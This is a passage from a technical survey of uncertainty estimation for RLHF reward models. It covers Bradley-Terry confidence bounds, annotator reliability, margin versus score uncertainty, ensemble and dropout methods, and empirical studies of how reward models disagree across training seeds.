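The norm on the left is √(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e), where e = θ̂ − θ*. It gives most weight to errors in directions that the comparisons cover well, so the bound allows large errors in directions they hardly cover. On the right, the number of features d appears because label noise can cause error in each of d directions. The term log(1/δ) grows as the required confidence rises, and a larger sample size n reduces the contribution of both terms. The constant C does not depend on the problem, but Zhu and colleagues do not give its value, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is. B is an upper limit on the length of θ. The term λB² covers directions in which the comparisons provide no information. The error there is limited only because θ̂ and θ* both lie within B of zero.

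The remaining factor is γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L is the largest possible length of a feature vector. This equals σ'(LB), the weight w of a comparison with margin LB. Label noise gives the loss a slope of order √(d/n) at θ*. If the loss curves at least γ times as strongly as Σ, its minimum is at most about √(d/n)/γ from θ*. But scores between −LB and LB allow margins of up to 2LB, so the value that guarantees this curvature is σ'(2LB), which Zhu and colleagues use in a later theorem on pairs taken from rankings.

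This factor, 1/γ, grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If all scores lie between −3 and 3, margins can reach 6 and 1/γ is about 405, compared with 4 if every pair is a near tie. The bound is then about 100 times larger, and bringing it back down would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons. This is a worst case because it treats every comparison as though it had the largest allowed margin. Das and colleagues keep each comparison's own weight in their analysis, so their bound on the loss from choosing the wrong answer grows only as √κ, where κ is their symbol for 1/γ. They argue that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable if the aim is to learn rewards and not just preference probabilities.

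By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in any margin θ · Δ is at most

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ · √(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ).

The second factor has the same form as the posterior standard deviation of the margin, but without the weights. In this setting, a margin with low estimated uncertainty provably cannot have a large error. Pessimism depends on this link, and Zhu and colleagues use it for a pessimistic policy. The guarantee covers all pairs at once, including those an optimiser picks after seeing the fitted rewards, so its intervals are wider. A 95% interval for one pair named in advance extends about 2 standard deviations either way, whereas the multiplier for all pairs at once is of order √d, which is about 45 for 2,048 features.

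Das and colleagues construct a case in which the estimate fails for lack of information. Suppose 999 of 1,000 prompts offer a pair with Δ = (1, 0), and the last offers a pair with Δ = (−0.5, 0.87). The true margin is 6.9 for every pair. Fifty comparisons on random prompts will probably miss the last prompt and all favour the better answer. Maximum likelihood, with the length of θ limited to its true value, then puts the whole coefficient on the first feature and predicts a margin of −6.9 for the last prompt. The estimate is badly wrong where H contains only the prior. Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt, but the average loss over all 1,000 prompts is less than 0.01.

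### Annotators who differ in reliability

The bound assumes that all annotators follow the same Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let some choose more reliably than others. They multiply the margin by a reliability s, which depends on characteristics such as the annotator's age and familiarity with language models:

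P(y beats y') = σ(s · [r(x, y) − r(x, y')]).

An annotator with s = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative s tends to choose the worse answer. The reliability s is also a weighted sum of features, and one of its coefficients has to be fixed in advance because doubling every s and halving every reward would leave all predictions unchanged.

Liu and colleagues fit rewards and reliabilities in turn by gradient descent. They prove that, as n grows, the error in a reward becomes normally distributed with variance zᵀK⁻¹z/n, where

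K = K_rr − K_rs K_ss⁻¹ K_sr.

K_rr is the average information that one comparison would provide about the reward coefficients if the reliabilities were known. K_ss is the corresponding information about reliability, and K_rs and K_sr describe how far the two can be confused. The subtracted term is the information lost because both must be estimated from the same labels, and this loss increases the variance.

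K_rr is the average of s²wΔΔᵀ. On a near tie, an annotator with s = 0.5 provides a quarter as much information as one with s = 1. An annotator with s = −1 provides as much as one with s = 1, because consistently wrong choices are just as informative once the model has learned that they are wrong. If margins are small and annotators see pairs at random, only information about the overall scale of the reward is lost. The extra variance in a margin is then proportional to the margin's square, so it is zero for a true tie.

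In simulations with three reward features, nominal 95% intervals for a reward contained the true value in 92–94% of runs with 200 comparisons and in about 95% with 600. Liu and colleagues then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, using 2,048 features from a small language model. They had about 34,000 training comparisons, or 16 per coefficient, compared with 40 to 120 in the simulations. The theorem assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows without limit, so it does not show that the intervals are accurate at this ratio. Liu and colleagues could not check the intervals on PRISM either, because the true rewards are unknown.

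### Score uncertainty and margin uncertainty

The formula √(zᵀH⁻¹z) gives the uncertainty of one answer's score. The uncertainty of the margin between two answers depends on the difference between their features and is given by √((z − z')ᵀH⁻¹(z − z')). The two formulas can give very different results.

Under the posterior from the example above, two answers that both have length 4 and differ by 1 in accuracy each have a score uncertainty of about 2.14, almost all of it from the length coefficient. But any error in that coefficient shifts both scores equally, so it cancels in the margin, whose uncertainty is only 0.063.

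*RewardUQ* bounds a preference as in the earlier ensemble example, by comparing the top of one answer's score interval with the bottom of the other's. With intervals of one standard deviation and a fitted margin of 0, the bounds here are 1.4% and 98.6%, whereas one standard deviation of the margin itself gives 48.4% to 51.6%. *RewardUQ* also counts a prediction as confident only if the two score intervals don't overlap. This pair would need a fitted margin above 4.28 to qualify, although the comparisons have determined its margin to within a few hundredths. The benchmark's calibration measure for bounds would not reveal the problem, because it penalises bounds that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide.

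These bounds do at least err on the safe side, as the standard deviation of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. A formula that Liu and colleagues use to compare answers from two language models lacks this protection. It adds the two score variances, on the grounds that the answers come from different models and are independent. The answers may be independent, but their scores use the same estimated coefficients, so the errors in the scores are not. The result can be too large or too small:

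| | Both of length 4, accuracy differs by 1 | Lengths −2 and 2 (relative to average), same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin uncertainty | 0.063 | 2.14 |
| Sum of score uncertainties | 4.28 | 2.14 |
| Square root of summed score variances | 3.02 | 1.51 |

Liu and colleagues publish two of their intervals, one for a pair of film reviews with an estimated margin of 0.02 and one for a pair of cocktail recipes with an estimated margin of 1.55. Both intervals extend about 1.16 either side of the estimate. A large component of uncertainty shared by most answers would produce such similar widths, and much of that component would cancel in a correct calculation, but two examples can't confirm that this is the cause. For dependent answers, they suggest adding the standard deviations instead, which is safe but has the same excess width as *RewardUQ*'s bounds.

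The shared length in the example acts like the free term C(x) in the Bradley-Terry loss, which shifts all rewards for a prompt together. The match is exact for a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its language. Such a feature cancels in every Δ, so comparisons add no information about its coefficient, and H has only λ in that direction. With λ = 1 and a feature that is 1 for French prompts, every score on a French prompt keeps an uncertainty of about 1 or more, even after a billion comparisons. More comparisons can still make the margins more precise.

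Zhu and colleagues make the same point with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). As λ approaches zero, the uncertainty of the first answer's score grows without limit, while the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores stays below 1. They therefore subtract a reference vector v from all features, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. A single v removes an offset that all prompts share, but C(x) varies by prompt, so removing it requires a reference answer to the same prompt.

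Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do use reference answers when they optimise a policy, but they calculate uncertainty with a matrix that sums zzᵀ over individual answers instead of ΔΔᵀ over pairs. This matrix measures how familiar an answer's features are, not how much can be learned about them from the comparisons. Suppose the 1,000 accuracy comparisons in the example are between answers of length 4 with accuracies of 0 and 1, and the other ten compare lengths 4 and 5 at an accuracy of 0. The matrix gives an uncertainty of 0.044 for the accuracy coefficient, reasonably close to the correct 0.063. But for a difference of 4 in length it gives 0.03 instead of 2.14, because the 2,000 answers of length 4 are counted as evidence about length. Zhang and colleagues multiply their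 uncertainty by a factor b, but no single factor can correct both numbers. This does not contradict their theorem, which assumes an infinitely wide network and holds if b is large enough for the direction in which the matrix most underestimates uncertainty.

Ensembles have the same problem with offsets, which *RewardUQ* addresses with the centring penalty mentioned earlier. For each training pair, it adds a multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to a member's loss. Any margin is compatible with a sum of zero, so the penalty can remove the arbitrary offset without changing the margin. But when the offset and the margins depend on the same coefficients, the penalty can affect both. In the example, a pair with accuracies 0 and 1 and a shared length of 4 has a reward sum of θ_accuracy + 8θ_length. Pulling this sum towards zero in 1,000 pairs makes ensemble members that agree about accuracy also agree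 about length. They then disagree less about how a long answer compares with a short one, even though there are still only ten comparisons that test length. A network with an intercept or features of the prompt can reduce this effect somewhat, because these can shift the sum towards zero without changing the margins.

A simpler solution is to subtract one response's reward from the other's before measuring the spread. For an ensemble, that means taking the standard deviation of the members' margins, where shared offsets cancel. For the linear head, it means using Δ in the formula, as Das and colleagues do. *RewardUQ*'s linear head has only the prior, without this correction or a centring penalty.

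### Leaving out the weights

The weights w depend on the fitted coefficients, so every update of θ̂ changes all the terms in H. The practical algorithm of Das and colleagues avoids recomputing them by using V = Σ ΔΔᵀ + λI, where each new comparison only adds a term. *RewardUQ* does the same.

In the example, V has entries of 1,001 and 11 instead of 251 and 3.5. The standard deviations roughly halve, from 0.063 to 0.032 for accuracy and from 0.53 to 0.30 for length. *RewardUQ* multiplies its uncertainties by an adjustable factor, so setting that factor to about 2 would undo most of this reduction here.

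No single factor would correct both standard deviations if the margins varied. Suppose that the 1,000 accuracy comparisons had margins of 3 instead of 0. The correct standard deviation for accuracy would then be 0.147, which is 4.7 times the unweighted value, while the ratio for length would still be 1.8. Multiplying both unweighted values by 1.8 would leave the uncertainty about accuracy 2.6 times too small, and multiplying both by 4.7 would make the uncertainty about length 2.6 times too large.

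Das and colleagues remark that changing the matrix does not affect their theoretical result, because H is never smaller than V/κ, apart from a change in λ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/w. But this bound allows the true standard deviation to be up to √κ times the unweighted one, or about 20 times if margins can reach 6. Das and colleagues also note that κ can grow exponentially with the size of the coefficients.

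The weights matter less when developers only want to choose which pairs to label, since that depends on the order of the uncertainties and not their size. In one experiment, Das and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to generate preferences between film reviews. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that the unweighted formula selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The order can still be wrong. A hundred comparisons along one direction at a margin of 3 contain less information (4.5 units) than thirty near ties along another (7.5 units), but under V, the first direction has the lower uncertainty.

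### Where language models depart from the theory

The theory takes the features as given. In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues say they hold the network that produces the features fixed for simplicity, whereas OpenAI also trained it when learning the reward for InstructGPT. H describes uncertainty about the coefficients of one set of features, but not about the features themselves.

The theory also assumes that some θ reproduces the true reward. Suppose that people like longer answers only up to a point. In half of 10,000 comparisons, they prefer length 2 to length 1 by a margin of 1. In the other half, they prefer length 3 to length 4 by the same margin. The best linear coefficient on length is zero, since the two halves cancel out, and its standard deviation computed from H is 0.02. The reward model therefore predicts a tie in every comparison, although the true margin is 1, which is an error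 of 50 standard deviations. As with the Borda-ranked reward, more comparisons would reduce the reported uncertainty but not the error.

The comparisons are also not always independent. Some developers ask labellers to rank K answers, then split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting these pairs still recovers the true coefficients, though less efficiently than fitting the whole rankings. H, however, is computed as if the pairs were independent. If the prior is weak, the answers are nearly tied and the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, the true variance of the coefficients is (K + 1)/3 times what H implies. That is 1.7 times for rankings of four answers and 3.3 times for rankings of nine.

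Finally, developers may use earlier labels to choose new comparisons. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten recent papers on this approach. Several of them adapt D-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing the data that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. In the accuracy-and-length example, one more length comparison would raise the determinant of H by 7%, compared with 0.1% for one more accuracy comparison.

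Choosing pairs based on earlier labels does not change the posterior, because the probability of the observed labels given θ is the same however the developers chose the pairs. It does undermine guarantees such as that of Zhu and colleagues, which treats the pairs as fixed and the labels as independent. If the choice of the fiftieth pair depended on the first 49 labels, the pairs reveal something about the noise in those labels. Self-normalised bounds, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues developed for linear bandits in 2011, solve this problem. They require only that the noise in each label averages zero given everything that came before, and they measure the accumulated noise relative to the accumulated information matrix. Das and colleagues prove a confidence bound for preference labels that also allows adaptive choices. After t comparisons, roughly d · log(t/d) replaces d in the bound,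 so the multiplier on the uncertainty grows slowly as the data accumulate.

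## Uncertainty from training: random seeds, pretraining and learned features

Most developers train the whole network rather than keeping the features fixed. The result then depends on the network's pretraining, its random starting weights and the order of the comparisons. Two training runs can end with different features that fit the same comparisons equally well.

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data resembling the training data but behave differently from one another on other data.

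In a set of comparisons, the accurate answer might always cite sources and the inaccurate one never do so. One reward model trained on them might give 3 points for accuracy and ignore citations, while another gives 3 points for citations and ignores accuracy. Both predict the right preference with 95% confidence for every pair, including held-out pairs of the same kind, so more such pairs would never distinguish the two models. But if an accurate answer without citations is compared with an inaccurate answer that has them, the first model scores the accurate answer 3 points higher and the second scores it 3 points lower.

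If a network learned to detect citations but not accuracy, its matrix H would have no entry for accuracy, so H would not show that this feature was missing.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of underspecification in reward models. The team first pretrained T5 language models from scratch, five at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

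There were three tasks. TL;DR uses comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpfulness uses comparisons between an assistant's replies. XSum/NLI uses labels on single examples instead of comparisons, and the reward model predicts whether a summary is consistent with its source.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. The smallest models averaged 65.8% on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for any task and model size. A developer who looked only at validation accuracy would have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

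The models differed much more in which answer they would select. Eisenstein and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and checked how often two reward models scored the same answer highest. By chance, they would agree about 6% of the time.

| Parameters | TL;DR, same pretraining seed | TL;DR, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds |
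|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless, because several of the answers may be about equally good, but the scores suggest that others matter. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score was 2.21 higher than for a single random summary. The rise was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds, and only 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds, a gap of 0.53 from the original model's score. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would have revealed less than half of this gap, and about a quarter of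 the corresponding gap for the smallest models.

Reward models also agreed less as training changed the policy. During RLHF on TL;DR, the team sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The preference data therefore constrained the reward least on the kind of answers that optimisation produced.

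An ensemble benefits from this variety. On TL;DR, the top-scoring of 64 summaries beat an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time when scored by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% when scored by an average over five fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% when scored by an average over five pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may favour models with similar errors, but a separately trained language model also preferred the pretraining ensemble on this task. On XSum/NLI, the kind of ensemble made little difference. Even the pretraining ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because all five members shared some errors.

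Each pretraining run covered less than one full pass through the text, so a new seed changed both the starting weights and the text the model saw. The experiment cannot show which change mattered more. All runs also used the same architecture and type of pretraining data, so the results may understate how much two unrelated language models would differ.

### When the spread of an ensemble is a posterior

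The spread of an ensemble measures how much the learned reward changes when developers repeat training with different arbitrary choices, and it can be very different from the spread of a Bayesian posterior. In the linear reward model, J has a single minimum, so every random seed gives the same coefficients if training converges. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds would therefore have no spread, even though the posterior standard deviation of the length coefficient in the earlier example was 0.53.

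If the model is linear and all distributions are Gaussian, however, it is possible to train an ensemble whose members are exact posterior samples. Suppose a single coefficient θ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and the data alone would give the estimate m with variance 1/q, so q measures the information in the data. The posterior then has mean qm/(q + λ) and variance 1/(q + λ).

Each ensemble member j gets two random ingredients. It has its own draw a_j from the prior, and it trains on targets with fresh noise added, of the same variance as the noise already in them. The noisy targets alone would give an estimate m_j, which varies around m with variance 1/q. The member then minimises

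q(θ − m_j)² + λ(θ − a_j)²,

which fits the noisy targets while pulling θ towards the member's own prior draw. The solution is

θ_j = (q·m_j + λ·a_j) / (q + λ).

Its average over members is qm/(q + λ), as required. The two sources of randomness are independent, so their variances add:

[q² · (1/q) + λ² · (1/λ)] / (q + λ)² = (q + λ) / (q + λ)² = 1/(q + λ).

This is the posterior variance. The same cancellation holds in matrix form for any number of coefficients. The noisy targets contribute the uncertainty that comes from the data, and the prior draws the uncertainty that comes from having too little data.

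Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, attribute the version with noisy targets to earlier work on linear regression. Their own method, anchored ensembling, keeps the prior draws but leaves the targets unchanged, so the variance is only λ/(q + λ)², which is λ/(q + λ) times the correct value. They prove that the ensemble has the right centre but in general underestimates the variance of each parameter.

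Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution could make up the difference, but this requires knowing q in advance, and for a neural network the equivalent of q is an enormous unknown matrix.

The recipe has to change for preference labels, because Gaussian noise can't be added to a choice between two answers. Instead, each comparison's loss can be multiplied by a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, such as a weight that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient of one comparison's loss has second moment σ'(θ · Δ)ΔΔᵀ if the labels follow the model, which is exactly what that comparison adds to H. The random weights therefore disturb the solution about as much as fresh label noise would.

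### What a shared starting point leaves out

Neural networks start from random weights, so a developer might use these as the prior draws and add the penalty ‖θ − θ_init‖² to each ensemble member's loss. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes this as one of two known ways to draw posterior samples from a linear model, provided that the targets are noisy and the penalty has the right strength. An even more basic requirement is that the starting weights differ between members. In an ensemble of reward models, nearly all of them are typically identical, because the members start from the same pretrained network and only the last layer is drawn at random.

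In the one-coefficient example, a shared starting value removes the prior's contribution to the spread. With noisy targets, the variance that remains is q/(q + λ)². The accuracy and length coefficients from the earlier example show the effect, together with a third feature that no comparison tests. Treating the near-tied comparisons as Gaussian data gives these standard deviations for λ = 1:

| Coefficient | Information in the data (q) | Posterior, and ensemble with both ingredients | Own prior draws, original targets | Shared starting value, noisy targets |
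|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 250 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| Length | 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Untested feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anchored ensembling gives the exact uncertainty for the untested feature, but understates it where data are plentiful and the uncertainty is already small. The ensemble with a shared starting value is accurate where data are plentiful, but gives zero uncertainty for the untested feature. Missing the uncertainty about an untested feature is the more dangerous error in preference optimisation, because the policy can produce answers with features that the comparisons never tested.

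Anchored ensembling also handles the accuracy-and-citations example well, where many comparisons fix the sum of the two coefficients but give no information about their difference. Pearce and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true posterior if the data determine some combinations of parameters completely and the others not at all. With λ = 1, the margin between the accurate answer without citations and the inaccurate one with them keeps a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.4), however many comparisons of the original kind the developers collect. Pearce and colleagues argue that neural networks partly satisfy these conditions, and anchored ensembles had an advantage over ordinary ones in their experiments, which did not include reward models.

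A penalty towards a shared pretrained network can still help keep what the network learned in pretraining. In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to a prior centred on that network, but the ensemble contains no samples from that prior. A stronger penalty shrinks the ensemble's spread further without adding information about the reward.

### The account from very wide networks

The linear recipe would be of limited interest if real networks were nothing like linear models. But a sufficiently wide network, under a particular scaling of its weights and learning rate, barely moves its individual weights during training, and its output is then close to linear in the change:

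f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here x is the whole input, θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, and the gradients ∇f(x, θ₀) serve as fixed features. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x') is the dot product of the gradients at inputs x and x'. It measures how much training on one input changes the output at the other. As the width goes to infinity, Θ stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

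If training minimises squared error on inputs X with targets Y, the final network is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [Y − f₀(X)],

where f₀ is the random function that the untrained network computes. On the training inputs, the formula gives f(X) = Y for every member. Far from them, Θ(x, X) is close to zero and each member keeps its own random starting value. This matches the usual intuition about ensembles, that members agree where there are data and disagree elsewhere.

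He and colleagues explain why the result is still not a posterior. The starting function f₀ follows a Gaussian process, so its values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The spread after training would equal a posterior's only if the covariance of f₀ were a multiple of Θ. Its covariance is instead the kernel K, which includes only the last layer's contribution to Θ. Training changes all the network's layers, but f₀ has too little variance to represent prior uncertainty about all of them. If K is a third of Θ at an input far from the data, the ensemble's standard deviation there is only 58% of the posterior's.

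He and colleagues add the missing variance by giving each ensemble member an extra random function δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · θ*, where θ* is a second, independent draw of starting weights with the last layer set to zero. δ stays fixed during training. With δ added, the starting function has covariance Θ, and each trained member is an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit, for noiseless targets. They also prove that these ensembles make more cautious predictions than standard ones in that limit.

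Reward models depart from this account because they use the logistic loss, have finite width, and may change their features substantially during fine-tuning. The members of an ensemble also share a pretrained network, so each starts as a random last layer applied to the same features z. If that network assigns the same features to two answers, every member starts with a margin of exactly zero between them. The members therefore start out in agreement about the pair, without any evidence that the answers are equally good.

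### Does the spread measure capacity instead?

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) reach a more negative conclusion with a simpler model in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. Each ensemble member is a linear regression on W random features, where W is larger than the number of data points, N. Training picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly, and the members differ only in their random features. Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single model with infinitely many features.

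The variance of the ensemble is therefore the average squared difference between one member and the infinitely large model. They interpret this variance as how much the prediction would change if the model had more capacity. It does not necessarily indicate how much the prediction would change with more data.

In a special case the two coincide up to a factor. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance at an input x is

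r²(x) · ‖h‖² / (W − N − 1),

where r²(x) is the posterior variance from a Gaussian process, and ‖h‖² measures the size of the function fitted by the infinitely large model. An ensemble can then rank inputs correctly by uncertainty, but the scale is arbitrary. With 6 data points, raising W from 200 to 2,000 reduces the variance to about a tenth, although nobody has collected any new data. Doubling all the targets quadruples it. For more realistic features the factor itself varies with x, so even the ranking can be wrong. In their experiments with ReLU features, a common type in neural networks, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance had clearly different shapes.

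Dern and colleagues' ensembles lose their spread at infinite width, whereas those described by He and colleagues' formula keep it. The theorems are compatible because the randomness has different sources. In He and colleagues' setting, each member starts from a random function, which persists away from the data. In Dern and colleagues' setting, the trained coefficients effectively start at zero, so the only variation comes from the random features, which average out as their number grows. A reward model with a very small random last layer is probably closer to Dern and colleagues' setting in this respect, since its starting function is nearly zero.

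Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that something similar happens inside large networks. He begins with an ensemble whose members are averages of M networks. The variance between these averages falls in proportion to 1/M, so with 64 networks in each, their standard deviation is an eighth of that between single networks. Almost all of the disagreement is then between networks within the same average, so comparing the averages misses it. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and hypothesises that a wide network also averages over many internal parts, which would make the predictions of separately trained wide networks too similar.

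The evidence comes from image classifiers. When Kirsch widened small networks that classify handwritten digits, the mutual information between the label and the choice of ensemble member fell while accuracy stayed about the same. The mutual information also fell on unfamiliar images of clothing. He then extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network and found nearly as much disagreement among them as in an ensemble of separately trained networks. This result is suggestive, but the extraction method explicitly rewards differences between sub-networks, so it may have produced some of the disagreement. Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible.

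He also connects the collapse to the neural tangent kernel, arguing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. The formula from He et al. shows that these networks agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, unless they start as the same function.

It is unclear whether reward models suffer from such a collapse. In the T5 experiments, models with the same pretraining seed agreed less often on the best of 16 answers as they grew, with agreement falling from 70% to 57% on TL;DR, whereas a collapse should raise agreement. But agreement on one top answer is a different measure from mutual information, and the largest of those models had only 3 billion parameters.

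### Which sources of variation each method captures

Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute, so developers use less demanding methods to get a spread of rewards. Many of these methods freeze the backbone, the pretrained network below the last layer, and vary only the last layer, or "head". Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each of several weight matrices. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network repeatedly, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time.

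| Method | Limited comparisons, given the features | Changes to the features in fine-tuning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Yes | No | No |
| Several heads on one frozen backbone | Only with resampled data or separate prior draws | No | No |
| LoRA ensemble | In part | Yes, within the range of the small corrections | No |
| Fully fine-tuned ensemble, one pretrained network | In part | Yes | No |
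| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | In part | Yes | Yes, for the seed |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Not directly | No | No |

Random initialisations and training noise make ensemble members' reward estimates differ somewhat where comparisons are scarce, but nothing guarantees that these differences match the epistemic uncertainty. Resampling the comparisons for each member would help.

Dropout has a Bayesian interpretation, due to Gal and Ghahramani, but a simple case shows how weakly its spread can depend on the data. Suppose that dropout switches off each feature of a linear head with probability ρ, scales up the remaining ones to compensate, and treats both answers in a pair alike. The variance of the margin is then

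ρ/(1 − ρ) · Σ θ_i²Δ_i².

For a fitted length coefficient of 0.5, a difference in length of 4 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.67, regardless of how many comparisons were used to fit the coefficient. If the comparisons provide no evidence about a feature and its fitted coefficient is zero, the feature adds no uncertainty. Dropout in deeper layers is harder to analyse, but it still varies only one trained network. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that dropout, like ensembles, may underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

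None of the methods that need less compute captures the variation from pretraining, which was the largest source of variation in the seed experiments. They also inherit any flaws in the shared backbone's representations. *RewardUQ* compared starting networks and found that the choice of backbone also affects accuracy.

### Whether the spread predicts the error

Members of an ensemble can disagree widely without their disagreement showing where the ensemble is wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on the TL;DR summaries before the T5 experiments. They fine-tuned every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, with a new random last layer and weights of 0 or 2 on the comparisons. This setup includes the substitute for noisy targets described above, but it does not give each member a separate prior draw for the backbone.

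They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which the reward model's uncertainty determines which pairs get labels. Their algorithm chose the most informative pair from each random batch of 16, up to 4,096 labels in total. Picking the pairs with the greatest variance between ensemble members was no better than picking at random. Picking the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50% was no better either, possibly because many of those pairs were noisy. Das and colleagues had more success with the linear-head formula, but they used simulated labels.

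Poor uncertainty estimates are only one possible reason for this failure. If all the pairs were about equally informative, no selection method could do much better than chance. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second test with known answers. They treated a reward model trained on all the human labels as an oracle, sampled new labels from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on part of this new data. For each pair, they compared the ensemble's variance with its error, measured as the KL divergence from the oracle's prediction. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found. They conclude that the estimates are poor, explaining at most 13% of the variance in the error.

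That verdict needs qualifying, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not have a correlation of 1. An answer with a large standard deviation may happen to have a small error. For a rough check, suppose that each error is a normal draw with the same standard deviation as the members, and that two-thirds of these standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median. The correlation between the logarithms of the squared error and the estimated variance would then be about 0.40 with 42 members. With 3 members it would be about 0.25, because three numbers give a poor estimate of a variance. These figures are close to the measured ones. They would be higher if the true uncertainties varied more between pairs, but how much they varied is unknown. A weak correlation could therefore mean either that the estimate is bad or that it is good but the uncertainties are all fairly similar.

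Rank correlation also ignores the size of the spread. An ensemble whose standard deviation is a tenth of the correct value for every pair has the same rank correlation as one whose standard deviation is correct. Johnson and colleagues found this kind of problem in their photograph experiment.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model, and proposed training several language models instead. They did not test this, but other work gives it some support. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, which did not involve pretrained language models, active learning with ensembles helped in about three-quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks. The T5 experiments later confirmed that different pretraining seeds produce more disagreement and better ensembles, but did not measure whether this disagreement tracks the error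 more closely, so the question remains open.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead calibrated its uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. On three preference datasets, the method ranked reward predictions by reliability better than the model-based uncertainty methods it was compared with. This fits the view that the spread of a model's own predictions is an imperfect guide to its errors. But the comparison used existing datasets, and the paper leaves broader tests during RLHF to future work.

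### How much newer reward models vary

Reward models built on newer language models still disagree between training runs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons in four categories. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and the preferred answer's score had an average variance across the ten models of between 4.2 and 5.6 in every category, a standard deviation of more than 2.

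Much of this came from offsets that cancel in the margin. The average variance of the margin was 2.37 for ordinary chat, 1.56 for safety, 0.80 for difficult chat and 0.09 for reasoning. A penalty based on the raw scores would treat reasoning as slightly more uncertain than ordinary chat (4.71 against 4.22), although its margin variance is 26 times smaller. The scale of these rewards is arbitrary, so the variances do not translate directly into preference probabilities.

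The figures also show that a reward model's errors on two answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated. If the errors were independent and equally large for both answers, the variance of the margin would be twice that of a single score. The measured values instead imply a correlation between the two scores of about 0.72 across ordinary chat and about 0.99 across reasoning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee et al., 2025) assumes that errors are independent across answers, which does not fit these measurements. *Risk-Aware Alignment* allows any pattern of correlation.

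Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation partly to limited data and partly to randomness in training. When all ten reward models are trained on the same data, the two causes act together, because the limited data are consistent with several reward functions and the random choices in training determine which one each model learns. Ten models trained on ten fresh datasets would probably vary more.

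Both papers model a learned reward as the true reward plus zero-mean Gaussian noise. Under this assumption, averaging enough reward models would recover the true reward, and the spread between them would measure their whole error. Repeated training on one dataset cannot test the assumption, because retraining exposes only the part of the error that changes from run to run.

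## Errors that all the models share

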